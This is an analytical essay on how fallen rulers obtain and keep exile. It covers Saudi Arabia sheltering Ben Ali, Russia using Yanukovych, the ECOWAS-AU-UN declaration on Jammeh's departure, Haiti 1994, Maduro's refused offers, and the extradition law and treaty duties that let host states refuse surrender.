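Ben Ali had governed Tunisia for 23 years when four weeks of protest drove him out on 14 January 2011. According to reports that Arab News relayed, his plane first tried to go to France, but President Nicolas Sarkozy and other countries' governments refused to admit him before Saudi Arabia accepted him. The aircraft flew over Malta, refuelled in Sardinia and went on to Jeddah. Ben Ali later said through his lawyer that he had planned from the start to fly to Jeddah, but only to take his family to safety before returning to Tunis, and that the plane had flown home without him.

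If Ben Ali had followed the colonial pattern, he would have gone to France. Tunisia was a French protectorate until 1956, and days before he fell, the French foreign minister offered Ben Ali's government help with policing the protests. But colonial ties had also given France a large Tunisian community, and many of its members were celebrating his departure.

The Saudi palace said it had taken in Ben Ali out of concern for the "exceptional circumstances" facing the Tunisian people and to support their country's security and stability, according to AFP's *Saudi Arabia takes in Ben Ali and family* (2011). It also said the kingdom stood entirely with the Tunisian people. Nahhas (2011) reported that the Saudis wanted to "defuse" tension on Tunisia's streets by taking him in.

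This explanation has some merit. Ben Ali had already lost power when he landed, so the Saudis did not end his rule. But if they had turned the plane around, he might have gone back to Tunis, where part of the security apparatus was still loyal to him, or to neighboring Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, openly regretted his fall. He was less dangerous to Tunisia in retirement on the Red Sea than he would have been in either place. The stated motive explains why the Saudis let him land much better than it explains why they ignored Tunisia's requests for his return and kept him for the rest of his life.

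From the beginning, Saudi Arabia limited what it offered Tunisia's ousted president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali. AFP's *Saudi keeps blackout on ousted Tunisian president* (2011) reported that the Saudis would treat him as a political refugee, not a head of state, and that officials and the media kept silent about what he was doing. Emirates 24/7 reported that soldiers were guarding his palace in Jeddah and that the government had not said how long he could stay.

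Tunisia's interim government formally requested Ben Ali's extradition from Saudi Arabia in February 2011. The charges included money laundering, possession of unlicensed weapons and inciting voluntary manslaughter, according to JURIST's *Tunisia seeks extradition of ousted president* (2011). The government also had to ask whether he was still alive, according to The National's *Tunisia demands Ben Ali's extradition from Saudi Arabia*.

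In June 2011 a Tunisian court sentenced Ben Ali and his wife in absentia to 35 years in prison and fined them $65.6 million. DW's *Tunisian trial* (2011) found few people in Tunis who expected ever to see the couple there again. In July another court gave him 15 years for possessing drugs and guns, after the judge refused his lawyers time to prepare a defence and consult their client, according to JURIST's *Tunisia ex-president Ben Ali sentenced in absentia to 15 years* (2011). Saudi Arabia could have cited that decision as a legal reason to refuse extradition, but it gave no answer at all. In January 2012 the judge trying him for the killing of 43 protesters said that Tunisia had asked for him twice and received no reply, according to Mail & Guardian's *Saudi Arabia mum on Tunisia’s Ben Ali extradition request* (2012).

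By staying silent rather than refusing to extradite Ben Ali, Saudi Arabia avoided giving reasons that lawyers and journalists could attack. It also left Tunisia to decide whether to start a quarrel, which Tunisia could not easily risk. President Moncef Marzouki said in early 2012 that he thought the Saudis would never extradite Ben Ali, though Tunisia would probably keep up the pressure, according to Naharnet's *Tunisia Leader Says Riyadh Unlikely to Hand Over Ben Ali*.

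The pressure did not last long. That February, Prime Minister Hamadi Jebali travelled to Riyadh and announced that Tunisia would not demand Ben Ali's return because its relationship with Saudi Arabia mattered more (Reuters 2012). Money was probably part of the reason. Tunisia's economy had shrunk after the revolution, and the new government needed loans and investment. Besides Crown Prince Nayef, the interior minister, Jebali met businessmen and officials of the Islamic Development Bank (AFP 2012). By then, continuing to shelter Ben Ali caused Saudi Arabia almost no trouble, and the new Tunisian government was in no position to offer anything in return for him.

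Tunisian military courts added life sentences against Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in 2012, but he never served them. He died in Jeddah on 19 September 2019, aged 83, and his family buried him in Medina.

It is still uncertain what the Saudis gained from sheltering Ben Ali. He was not their client, and they never used him against his successors. Prince Nayef may have had a personal tie to him, having dealt with him for decades through the Tunis-based council of Arab interior ministers. The Saudis may also have wanted to avoid seeing an Arab ruler put on trial, particularly in 2011, when Saudi troops entered Bahrain to help its king survive an uprising. But they may not have needed a large gain, because once he had arrived and Tunisia had stopped insisting on his return, handing him over would have embarrassed the kingdom more than keeping him did.

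### Yanukovych in Russia

Russia's reception of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, was far more deliberate. On 21 February 2014, after security forces had shot dozens of protesters in Kyiv, he signed an agreement with the opposition to hold early elections. He left Kyiv that night, and parliament voted to remove him the next day. Border guards in Donetsk stopped him from flying out, so he continued by road towards Crimea, where Russia had a naval base. Russian forces then took him to Russia.

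Vladimir Putin described the operation a year later in a Russian television documentary. He said he had called the heads of the security services and the defence ministry to the Kremlin and ordered them to save Yanukovych's life. Yanukovych's enemies, he said, intended to kill him and had placed heavy machine guns along his route. The meeting lasted until about seven in the morning on 23 February. Putin said that as it ended, he told the same officials to begin work on "returning" Crimea to Russia.

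Yanukovych was useful to Russia as long as he was alive, in its hands and still claiming to be president. On 28 February he told the press in the southern Russian city of Rostov-on-Don that he was still Ukraine's lawful president. On 3 March, when Russian soldiers already controlled much of Crimea, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations held up a letter at the Security Council in which Yanukovych asked Putin to send troops to restore order. Because Yanukovych still claimed the presidency, Russia could present an invasion as help that Ukraine's government had requested.

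The next day Putin told journalists that Russia had helped Yanukovych on purely humanitarian grounds, and that he had no political future. The humanitarian motive may have been real, since Yanukovych was in danger, and Putin evidently didn't plan to restore him to power at that point. But it wasn't the only motive. That same week Russia was using Yanukovych's signature to justify taking part of his country, and it stopped needing him once it had annexed Crimea on 18 March. In April Yanukovych told reporters that he had been wrong to invite the troops.

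In January 2019 a Kyiv court convicted him in his absence of treason and complicity in waging an aggressive war, largely because of his letter appealing to Putin, and sentenced him to 13 years. In April 2025 another Kyiv court gave him 15 years over his flight, for inciting members of his guard to desert and organising their illegal passage across the border. Using an exile in this way also makes him more dependent on his host, because every service he performs makes a safe return less likely.

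Moscow may have tried to use him again. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion began, the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, citing intelligence sources, reported that he was in Minsk and that the Kremlin was preparing to declare him president. Russian state media published an appeal in his name urging President Volodymyr Zelensky to stop the fighting. The Russian army failed to take Kyiv, and nothing came of the plan, if there was one. The European Union cited his alleged part in it when it imposed sanctions on him and his son that August. He was still in Russia in February 2026, according to DeSisto and Nugent. After twelve years and two failed or abandoned attempts to use him, he has little left to offer Moscow. But sheltering him shows other clients how Russia treats its friends, and that may be reason enough to keep him.

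### Why Russia and Saudi Arabia recur

Saudi Arabia is known for sheltering fallen rulers because of a few prominent guests, but unlike Russia, it is not one of the five leading hosts of exiled dictators. Some of its guests also don't count as dictators. Nawaz Sharif, whom it took in from Pakistan in 2000, had won an election. So had Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi of Yemen, who fled there in 2015, though he had been the only candidate.

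Saudi Arabia and Russia have similar advantages for a deposed leader. In each, one ruler or family can decide to admit him and expect the courts, press and legislature to go along. Neither belongs to the International Criminal Court. Weaker states also depend on both so heavily for energy, loans, jobs or security that a successor government may stop asking for his return, as Tunisia did with Ben Ali. Ukraine had every reason to go on demanding Yanukovych, but its relations with Russia were already so bad that his presence there could hardly make them worse. A host can therefore ignore a successor that badly needs it or is already at war with it. A successor is most likely to get its former leader back when it has something to trade and the host wants to preserve the relationship.

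Russia mostly shelters people from its own sphere of influence. Askar Akayev, the president of Kyrgyzstan whom protesters overthrew in 2005, lived in Russia for 16 years and taught at Moscow State University. Moscow made no visible attempt to restore him and remained on good terms with his successors, who let it keep an airbase in their country. But Russia does not take everyone from the region. Kyrgyzstan's next president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, had quarrelled with Moscow, and Russian television attacked him in the weeks before he fell in 2010. He settled in Belarus. Stratfor describes the same pattern among French-speaking African leaders, some of whom lost power after trying to reduce France's influence and had to seek refuge with France's rivals or in a neutral country.

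Saudi Arabia has been less selective about past loyalty. Amin had not been a Saudi client in the way Yanukovych had been a Russian one, and Ben Ali had depended more on France and the United States. The kingdom has wanted most of them to keep quiet. Its humanitarian language is somewhat easier to believe than Russia's because it had fewer political uses for the people it protected. Still, it applied that language to the ruler's safety and not to his victims' claims. The palace said in January 2011 that it stood with the people of Tunisia, but a year later it had not answered letters from Tunisia's military tribunal.

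## How exit deals are negotiated and what they promise

Ben Ali and Yanukovych fled without written terms, so their hosts could decide afterwards what to offer them. Yahya Jammeh of Gambia bargained before he left. On 21 January 2017, the day he flew into exile, ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations issued a 14-clause declaration setting out what they would do for him. Nearly ten years later, most of those clauses can be checked against what happened.

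### How Jammeh came to leave

Jammeh had ruled for 22 years when he lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow, the candidate of an opposition coalition, by 39.6 percent to 43.3. He conceded the next day. On 7 December Fatoumata Jallow-Tambajang, one of the coalition's leaders, told the British newspaper The Guardian that the new government would prosecute him within a year. Two days later Jammeh rejected the result and demanded a new vote. He cited a correction to the count that had cut Barrow's lead from about 51,000 votes to 19,000, but the threat of a trial may have mattered more. A coalition's promise of safety is hard to believe when any of its members can publicly contradict it.

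ECOWAS sent mediators and prepared troops at the same time. President Muhammadu Buhari of Nigeria led the mediation with John Mahama of Ghana, who had just lost an election and accepted the result. *In Defense of Democracy* (Odigie 2017) reports that both men held talks with Jammeh on 13 January, alongside the presidents of Liberia and Sierra Leone. The talks failed. Barrow had meanwhile gone to Senegal for his safety, and on 19 January he took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Dakar and asked ECOWAS for military help. The UN Security Council voted unanimously the same day to support the bloc's efforts. According to UNU-MERIT, a research institute of the United Nations University, 4,000 soldiers from Ghana, Mali, Nigeria, Senegal and Togo had massed at the border.

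By then Jammeh had almost no chance of winning a fight, and his army chief had said he would not make his men die in one. In the model of the ruler's choice described earlier, even a doubtful offer of exile is better than fighting with so little chance of winning.

The last two mediators were Alpha Condé of Guinea and Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania, which did not belong to ECOWAS and had no soldiers in the operation. After several hours with them on 20 January, Jammeh agreed "in principle" to hand over power, but Capital FM (2017) reported that they had not settled how and where he would live. An adviser to Condé said Jammeh could have asylum in a country of his choice. In October 2025 The Point, a Gambian newspaper, reported Jammeh as saying that he had wanted to retire to his farms and that the mediators told him the coalition feared his influence over the people and the army. If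 that is accurate, he settled for exile, which did not need the approval of Barrow's side, after first asking for a retirement at home that only Barrow's side could have made safe.

Jammeh flew out late on 21 January, stopped briefly in Guinea and went on to Equatorial Guinea. One of Barrow's advisers said that more than $11 million had disappeared from the treasury in Jammeh's last weeks, and a cargo plane reportedly carried off some of his luxury cars. Barrow's government gave conflicting accounts of the missing money. Because a successor cannot easily recover what has already been flown out, goods a ruler receives before leaving are more valuable to him than promises about the years afterward.

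### Why Equatorial Guinea took him

Equatorial Guinea had few dealings with Gambia, is about 3,000 kilometres away, and belongs to neither ECOWAS nor the International Criminal Court. According to a less certain report in Gambiana, Jammeh turned down Nigeria, Guinea and Mauritania, which were all willing to take him. He would have had reason to avoid Nigeria and Guinea, which belonged to both the court and ECOWAS, the regional bloc that had just forced him out. Nigeria had also given up an earlier guest, Charles Taylor.

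President Teodoro Obiang presented his offer as a service to peace. His government's spokesman said on 24 January that Jammeh would have "all the guarantees of security" and that Obiang had persuaded him to avoid an armed confrontation (Africanews, 2017). A year later, Obiang told French broadcasters that his country deserved congratulations because Jammeh had been ready to fight until Obiang telephoned and asked him to give up power (Africanews, 2018). The opposition in Equatorial Guinea had condemned the decision but could not reverse it.

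Lucas Olo Fernandes, a lawyer from Equatorial Guinea, gives a less generous account in *Equatorial Guinea and Jammeh's equation*. He writes that Condé interceded with Obiang, who saw a chance to win the trust of other African governments and to appear as a supporter of democratic transitions after 38 years in power. Obiang needed the goodwill because his son, the country's vice-president, was about to stand trial for corruption in Paris, and Equatorial Guinea was trying to present the case as an attack on Africa. The country also won a seat on the UN Security Council for 2018 and 2019. It is hard to say how much taking in Jammeh contributed to any of this, because Obiang had been buying influence for years, for example by giving $20 million for the headquarters of a committee that coordinates African intelligence services.

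Obiang himself gave a motive for continuing to shelter Jammeh after January 2017, when averting a war was no longer a reason. In mid-January 2018 he said he would consult his lawyers if anyone asked for Jammeh, but warned that pursuing a man who had agreed to leave power would set a bad precedent. Later that month, after meeting Condé, he said that neither of them would accept an extradition request. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Equatorial Guinea president says Gambia's Jammeh 'will not be extradited'*, he called Jammeh's protection a "guarantee for other African leaders" that nobody would harass them after they left office. Obiang, then 75, was presumably thinking partly of himself. Olo Fernandes agrees that Obiang fears a precedent that someone could later use against his own circle. This interest doesn't depend on Jammeh's usefulness and will last as long as Obiang or his family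 governs.

### What the declaration promised

The UN's office for West Africa (UNOWAS) published the text as the *Joint Declaration by the ECOWAS, the AU and the UN*. Its first three clauses recount the mediation and praise Jammeh's "statesmanship", and the rest contain the promises.

| Clause | What it promises | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dignity, security and rights for Jammeh as a citizen, party leader and former head of state | Gambia's government |
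| 5 | The same for his family, ministers, officials, security officers and supporters | Gambia's government |
| 6 | No legislation inconsistent with clauses 4 and 5 | Gambia's government |
| 7 | No intimidation or harassment of his followers | Gambia's government |
| 8 | No seizure of property "lawfully belonging" to him, his family or his followers | Gambia's government |
| 9, 10 | National reconciliation, and security forces kept intact | Gambia's government |
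| 11 | No undue harassment, pressure or sanctions against his hosts | Other governments |
| 12 | Jammeh leaves "temporarily" on 21 January and keeps his rights | Jammeh |
| 13 | Freedom to return at any time he chooses | Gambia's government |
| 14 | A halt to military operations | ECOWAS |

Only clauses 12 and 14 concern something that the named party could do alone. In most of the others, the three organisations "commit to work with the Government of The Gambia" to ensure that it does something, and in clause 7 they merely urge it to. A commitment to work with the government requires some effort from the organisations but places no new obligation on the government. The organisations can keep their word even if the government does not comply.

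The declaration also has no penalty for a government that refuses to cooperate, no judge to decide whether it has refused, and no end date. Barrow's government therefore stood to lose nothing by ignoring it. ECOWAS had just put an army on the border, so it had the means to punish a breach. But it had sent that army to support Barrow, and nobody could expect it to invade again to protect Jammeh from him.

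Several clauses give Jammeh only what the law already gave him. Clause 4 protects his rights "as provided for" by Gambia's 1997 constitution and other laws, under which a court could presumably try him. Clause 8 covers lawful property but does not settle which of his assets were stolen. Clause 13 refers to international human rights law, which gives people a right to enter their own country but no right to avoid arrest on arrival. The text never uses the words "amnesty" or "immunity".

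This was deliberate. According to UNOWAS's *Transcription de la conference de presse*, Mohamed Ibn Chambas, the UN envoy who took part in the talks, told journalists a few days later that the UN's legal department had studied the document to make sure nobody could mistake it for a licence for impunity. He added that the three organisations and the two presidents had no power to waive Gambian law for anyone.

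The text still allowed Jammeh to describe his departure as a temporary sacrifice for his country, and it stopped an invasion he would have lost. He may also have read it more hopefully than its drafters did, or hoped that others would.

### Whether anyone signed

The day after Jammeh left, Senegal's foreign minister, Mankeur Ndiaye, dismissed the declaration in a Reuters interview carried by CNBC Africa. He said that Jammeh's own team had "concocted" it to obtain what amounted to impunity, and that it "was signed by no one". He added that no ECOWAS head of state had approved it and that Barrow had not known of it before its publication. Yet the AU and the UN had published it as a joint declaration, and ECOWAS put it on its website. Chambas called it a political declaration by the three organisations, meant to get Jammeh out peacefully, rather than an agreement they had signed with him. He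 also said there was no secret document.

In an October 2025 audio message, Jammeh said that Condé, Aziz, Chambas and Halifa Sallah had signed a memorandum in his presence. He identified Sallah, a politician, as signing for Barrow's coalition. According to Gambiaj.com's *As Elections Near, Jammeh Declares November Return Under UN-Backed Deal* (2025), he said the memorandum let him come home after six months without preconditions. Gambia's information ministry replied that "no such agreement exists", as Justice Info's *Gambia vows to arrest ex-dictator Jammeh should he return* reports.

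The evidence is mostly against Jammeh. If his story is true, Chambas denied a document within days of signing it. Accounts also differ on how long Jammeh had to stay away. A supporter at a rally in January 2020 said the agreement allowed him back after three years, but the published text sets no period. When his party complained to the UN, it demanded full implementation of the joint declaration, according to the Panafrican News Agency, although a signed memorandum with a fixed date would have supported its case much better. But Chambas and the Gambian government both have reasons to deny any promise that looks like impunity, and the mediators may have said more to Jammeh in his office than they were willing to write down.

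Signatures from the three organisations would have changed less than Jammeh suggests, because the declaration still would not have bound Gambia. When members from Jammeh's home region asked in parliament whether both sides had respected it, the justice minister, Dawda Jallow, replied that Gambia was not a party to it and that he could not tell. Jaiteh, in *Jarrol NAM Seeks Enlightenment on Jammeh's Exit*, also reports that another member, Almameh Gibba, asked about the protection of Jammeh's property. The deputy speaker, Seedy Njie, who had been Jammeh's last information minister, ruled the question out.

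### What became of the promises

ECOWAS kept clause 14 only in the narrow sense that its forces did not attack. On 22 January, within a day of Jammeh's departure, troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana and Mali were moving into Gambia to search for weapons and mercenaries. Barrow asked them to stay for six months, and they stayed for years. When a journalist told Chambas that Mauritania considered this a violation of the declaration, he answered that it was up to ECOWAS to decide how long the mission lasted. Jammeh was in no position to object, because he had given up the army that might have fought for him.

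The promise to his hosts in clause 11 has also held, though nobody has tested it. Olo Fernandes found in 2025 that Gambia had not asked for Jammeh's surrender and that neither ECOWAS nor the UN was pressing for it. Gambian officials had visited Equatorial Guinea several times and secured trade agreements and diplomatic relations. Most of the pressure on Obiang has come from victims. "By what right can one dictator protect another from justice?" asked Baba Hydara, the son of a murdered newspaper editor, in TRIAL International's *Dictator Obiang Cannot "Protect" Yahya Jammeh From Justice* (2018).

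Jammeh has been physically safe, but only because he has stayed abroad. A truth commission in Gambia found that the state had killed 240 to 250 people under his rule, and in 2022 the government accepted its recommendations and promised to prosecute 70 people, including him. Many of his followers have done better than clause 5 alone would explain. The leaders of his party allied with Barrow, whose government needed votes, and some of them hold high office. Others have gone to prison abroad. In 2024 a court in Switzerland, which had made no promises to Jammeh's former interior minister, Ousman Sonko, sentenced him to 20 years for crimes against humanity.

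ECOWAS heads of state have approved a special tribunal, partly Gambian and partly international, for crimes of the Jammeh era, and Gambia has passed laws setting up a special prosecutor's office and a "special accountability mechanism". Clause 4 protects only Jammeh's legal rights, which a fair trial does not violate, but his supporters could still argue that clause 6 was meant to prevent exactly this kind of legislation. Another ruler would not want to rely on a guarantor that helps to create a court for the man it undertook to protect.

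The tribunal's lack of money may be Jammeh's best protection from it. The first special prosecutor took office in April 2026, but in October Jallow told a meeting of the International Criminal Court in Sierra Leone that the tribunal still lacked lasting funding. He compared the progress so far to foundations, not a finished building, according to The Point's *Gambia's Special Tribunal needs funding to deliver justice, Justice Minister tells ICC* (2026).

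Clause 8 protected very little. Barrow's government set up a commission of inquiry into Jammeh's assets and has since auctioned some of them and taken over others. A 2025 inventory valued the confiscated property at about $17 million, according to AfricaLog's *Gambie : Les fonds de Yahya Jammeh seront récupérés avec l'aide des États-Unis* (2026). Jammeh complained in a September 2026 recording that Barrow had stolen his property and given it to enemies and relatives, though he said he would be happy for ordinary Gambians to have it, according to The Point's *Jammeh denies role in destabilizing Gambia* (2026).

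Some of the money has now reached a fund for his victims. Jammeh's wife had set up a trust that bought a mansion in Potomac, Maryland, and American authorities sued to confiscate it as the proceeds of corruption. They won in 2022. *U.S. to transfer D186M ex-president Jammeh forfeited funds to Gambia* (The Point, 2026) reports that the United States agreed in September 2026 to transfer the proceeds for the benefit of victims under a Gambian law of 2023. Gambia's reparations commission, which had begun paying victims in January, announced on 20 October that it had received $2,573,414.10, *Funds from sale of former Gambian ruler's US property to be used* (John, 2026) reports. This did not break clause 8, because an American court had decided that the house was not lawfully his and the United States had never joined in the promise.

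Jammeh has pressed hardest for the right to return promised in clauses 12 and 13. In January 2020, thousands of his supporters marched outside the capital, Banjul, to demand it. A government spokesman said that Barrow had never signed or even seen any accord, and that the state could not guarantee Jammeh's safety if he came without permission, according to DW's *Thousands march in Gambia for ex-ruler Yahya Jammeh's return* (2020). The next day, Chambas issued a statement for the UN, one of the guarantors. It congratulated the security forces on a peaceful demonstration and asked all sides to avoid violence, but did not mention the declaration (UNOWAS, *Statement of Mohamed Ibn Chambas, UN Special Representative for West Africa*, 2020). ECOWAS, another guarantor, also issued a statement that did not mention the declaration, according to Gambiana (2020).

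Jammeh announced in October 2025 that he would return the following month. The government promised to investigate, arrest and prosecute him if he did, and he stayed away. In September 2026 he was still in Equatorial Guinea, sending audio messages. Olo Fernandes places him near Mongomo, in the far east of the mainland, where most people speak only Fang and there are few mosques for Jammeh, a devout Muslim. On a literal reading, nobody has broken clause 13, because the threat of arrest does not bar him from returning.

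Gambia's presidential election on 5 December 2026 did not improve Jammeh's prospects. Gibba, the member who had asked about Jammeh's property, had filed to run for a faction of the party that rejects the alliance with Barrow. He wanted Jammeh to be heard in the national reconciliation process, according to The Point's *Gibba plaide pour que toutes les voix, y compris celles de Jammeh* (2026). allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026) reports that Barrow won a third term with 309,774 votes (39.3 percent) against 272,222 (34.5 percent) for Ousainou Darboe. Jammeh had lost with almost the same share as Barrow's ten years earlier.

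Barrow can now stay in office until 2032, according to Reuters' *Gambia's Barrow holds off six challengers to win third term as president* (2026). He originally promised to lead a three-year transition. He also pledged to introduce a two-term limit and blames the opposition for blocking it in parliament, according to ABC News' *President Adama Barrow secures controversial third term in Gambia's election* (2026). Even a personal promise from Barrow in 2017 might therefore have been worth little to Jammeh, who will be 66 when the new term ends.

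### Haiti, 1994: a departure that Washington paid for

General Raoul Cédras, who had overthrown Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991, obtained more practical terms after breaking an earlier exit deal. Under that deal, signed on Governors Island in New York in July 1993, Cédras was to retire and Aristide was to return by 30 October, with an amnesty for the coup. That October, an American ship carrying military trainers turned back because of an armed crowd at the docks in Port-au-Prince, and Cédras stayed. The outsiders had offered him safety without showing that he would face serious consequences if he refused it.

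The UN Security Council authorised an invasion of Haiti in July 1994. On 18 September, American paratroopers took off for Haiti while Jimmy Carter, the former US president, was still negotiating in Port-au-Prince with Senator Sam Nunn and the retired general Colin Powell. The military government accepted terms that evening and the planes turned round. Haiti's military leaders would take "early and honorable retirement" once parliament had passed an amnesty, or by 15 October at the latest. Without that deadline, Raoul Cédras, the head of the military, could have stayed on for as long as parliament kept debating.

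The agreement did not require Cédras to leave the country, and he first said he would not. American officials then made leaving more attractive by arranging asylum in Panama and a chartered plane, flying some of his relatives and associates to the United States, and agreeing to rent three houses that belonged to him and his family. The Treasury also released accounts it had earlier frozen to put pressure on the regime. Cédras left for Panama on 13 October, and Aristide returned two days later.

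In 1994 the United States was restoring Aristide, whom Cédras had overthrown, so it was not Cédras's patron. But it could make him a better offer than Jammeh's guarantors could make Jammeh, because it owned or controlled most of what it promised. It could unfreeze a bank account in New York without the cooperation of Aristide's government. The houses were in Haiti, where Aristide's supporters might have taken them over, but having an American tenant made that less likely while the lease lasted.

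The payments were probably small compared with the cost of an invasion or even another month of sanctions, but they were hard to defend in public because soldiers and paramilitaries had killed thousands of Haitians under Cédras's rule. The payments also did not resolve his legal position. In 2000 a Haitian court sentenced him in his absence to life in prison for his part in a 1994 massacre in the Raboteau slum, but Panama did not hand him over.

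### Venezuela, 2025: the offers Maduro refused

Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela reportedly had several chances to leave before American forces seized him in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York for trial. Much of what is known about these chances comes from anonymous sources. The Trump administration also stood to benefit from such accounts, because a raid looks more justified if the target has turned down generous terms.

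In October 2025 the Miami Herald reported, citing anonymous sources, that senior Venezuelans had sent Washington proposals through Qatar under which Maduro would hand power to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez. The reports named Qatar and Turkey as possible homes for him. Rodríguez called the story false. President Donald Trump and Maduro both confirmed that they spoke by telephone in November. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Maduro said on the call he would leave if he and his family received a full amnesty, the United States lifted its sanctions on them and on more than 100 officials, and the case against him at the International Criminal Court ended. He also wanted Rodríguez to lead an interim government. Trump reportedly rejected most of these terms and gave him a week to leave for a destination of his choice.

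The New York Times, citing unnamed Americans and Venezuelans involved in the talks, reported after the raid that Maduro had turned down exile in Turkey in late December. The Washington Post revealed the offer from Russia, which it said Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, had discussed with the American ambassador to the Holy See on Christmas Eve. An anonymous source told the paper that Maduro could have enjoyed his money and that Vladimir Putin would have guaranteed his security. The Vatican did not deny that a conversation had taken place, but it complained that the published account was inaccurate.

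Officials have given less detail on the record. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said on the day of the raid that Maduro had received several "very generous" offers, and Senator Lindsey Graham said Maduro could have been in Turkey. It is fairly safe to say, then, that Washington would have let him go somewhere. The guarantee from Putin and the exact terms of the November call are much less certain.

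He seems to have taken the danger of a raid seriously and to have believed that he could escape it, which may explain his refusal. The New York Times had reported in early December, again from anonymous sources, that he kept changing his phones and the places where he slept and was relying more heavily on Cuban bodyguards. These precautions make it less likely that he thought the Americans were bluffing, although there is some evidence for that explanation too. He had survived sanctions, a rival president whom dozens of countries recognised in 2019 and a botched landing by mercenaries in 2020. He danced at rallies in December, which reportedly annoyed officials in Washington, and on 1 January state television broadcast an interview in which he offered to talk to the United States about drugs and oil.

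Maduro may also have doubted that any refuge would last. American prosecutors had charged him with drug trafficking offences in 2020, and the reward for his arrest was $50 million. Qatar houses a large American airbase and Turkey is an American ally in NATO, so Washington could later have offered either country a good deal in return for handing him over. Russia was less vulnerable to such pressure, but it was negotiating with Trump over Ukraine, and a personal guarantee from Putin might not outlast him. Reuters reported that Maduro asked his pursuers to drop their claims, which fits this explanation well because he would have needed that less if he had trusted his host. Jammeh had an easier choice in this respect, because no foreign court had charged him when he left.

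Together, these two doubts could have led to a refusal. On the scale used earlier for the ruler's choice, a ruler with a 40 percent chance of surviving in office and a host who is only 60 percent reliable would refuse a deal, though neither factor would be enough alone. The Russian offer may have made the host more reliable without changing the ruler's chance of surviving in office.

A third possibility is that Maduro would not abandon the people around him, or that they would not let him go. He reportedly made a request on behalf of more than 100 officials, which supports this, since any of them could have ended up in an American court or lost their money after he left. A dispute over who would succeed him is a less likely reason for the talks to have failed. After the raid, while Maduro was in jail in Brooklyn, Rodríguez became acting president and Washington chose to work with her, which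 is roughly what he had reportedly asked for.

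## What the law lets a host refuse

A later government can ask the host to send the ruler back, whatever an exit deal promises. General international law does not oblige a state to extradite anyone. Any such duty comes from a treaty between the two countries or from wider treaties on torture and international crimes, all of which leave the host some room to refuse.

### From request to decision

India, which has sheltered Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh since 2024, has a fairly typical extradition procedure. Under *The Extradition Act, 1962*, as amended, a foreign government applies through its diplomats. The Indian government then decides whether to send the case to a magistrate. If it does, the magistrate orders the person's arrest and hears evidence from both sides, including any evidence that the offence was political. A magistrate who finds no case to answer must free the person. Otherwise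 the magistrate can send the person to prison and report to the government, which makes the final decision. The government can also stop the proceedings at any time if it thinks surrender "unjust or inexpedient", including for political reasons.

A court in this system can block a surrender that ministers want, but it can't force one they oppose. Britain has long divided the decision in much the same way. In Russia or Saudi Arabia, the choice is entirely political.

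A host can often extradite someone without a treaty. India's government may treat a convention that India and the requesting country have both joined as an extradition treaty for the crimes it covers, and some states surrender people as a courtesy. The lack of a treaty therefore helps a host that wants to refuse more than it hinders one that wants to agree.

### The usual grounds for refusal

Many extradition laws allow a host to refuse if the offence was political. European states developed this exception in the nineteenth century to protect failed rebels, and it suits fallen rulers less well. Marcos Pérez Jiménez, a former dictator of Venezuela living in Miami, invoked it when his successors accused him of embezzlement. An American appeals court rejected the argument in 1962 because he had allegedly stolen for himself and not in the course of an uprising, and the United States extradited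 him the next year. Modern treaties usually exclude murder and other serious violence from the exception.

The risk of torture or execution is a stronger ground for refusal. The Convention against Torture forbids its members to send anyone to a country where he would be in danger of torture, however serious his crimes. European states also may not return a person who faces a real risk of execution. Huda's *The ultimate penalty?* traces this rule to the European Court of Human Rights' 1989 judgment in *Soering v United Kingdom*. Canada has for years declined to deport Noor Chowdhury, a former army officer whom a Bangladeshi court sentenced to death for the 1975 assassination of Hasina's father, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman. Hasina's government repeatedly asked for his return. A requesting state can remove this obstacle by promising not to carry out the death penalty, and India's extradition act guarantees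 a life sentence instead of death for people whom abolitionist countries return.

A host may also object that the court convicted the ruler in his absence. The UN's model extradition treaty of 1990 allows refusal if he had no proper chance to defend himself and will not get a retrial. An Ethiopian court convicted Mengistu Haile Mariam in absentia of genocide in 2006, but he stayed in Zimbabwe. Foysal (2026) notes in *Prosecuting the Head of Government in Absentia for International Crimes* that states have rarely managed to enforce such verdicts against former leaders.

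Finally, some countries do not extradite their own citizens. Alberto Fujimori resigned as president of Peru while in Tokyo in 2000, and Japan refused to return him because he was also a Japanese citizen. He was safe until he flew to Chile in 2005, apparently hoping to return to Peruvian politics. Chile arrested him and, in 2007, extradited him to Peru. Where this rule applies, a host can create a ground for refusal by granting its guest citizenship.

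### Duties to exclude, try or arrest

A ruler suspected of atrocities usually doesn't qualify as a refugee. Article 1F of the 1951 Refugee Convention excludes anyone if there are serious reasons to believe he committed war crimes, crimes against humanity or a serious non-political crime before he arrived. This is a lower standard than a criminal trial requires. But exclusion only denies him refugee status, and the host may still let him stay under its own law. If he would face torture at home, the host may not be able to send him there lawfully. Canada's refugee board rejected Chowdhury's claim in 2002, and he was still living in Toronto two decades later.

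The Convention against Torture goes further by requiring a host that does not extradite a suspected torturer to submit his case to its own prosecutors. In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, explained that prosecution is the obligation and extradition is an option that releases the host from it. The host must begin an inquiry as soon as it has reason to suspect someone on its territory of torture, even if no other state has requested his extradition.

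All members of the UN Convention against Torture share an interest in its duty to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, so any member can object when a host neglects that duty, even if none of the victims were its citizens. But the duty covers only torture committed after the host joined the convention, and prosecutors may drop a case for lack of evidence. Members can also refuse to let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about the convention, as Saudi Arabia did when it joined in 1997.

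Members of the International Criminal Court must arrest and hand over anyone under a warrant from the court, but some have not done so. South Africa let Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, fly home in 2015, and Mongolia welcomed Vladimir Putin in 2024. The court's judges found that both countries had breached their duty, but neither suffered a serious penalty. Both hosts could argue that a sitting head of state is immune from arrest. A member sheltering a former ruler would have a weaker argument.

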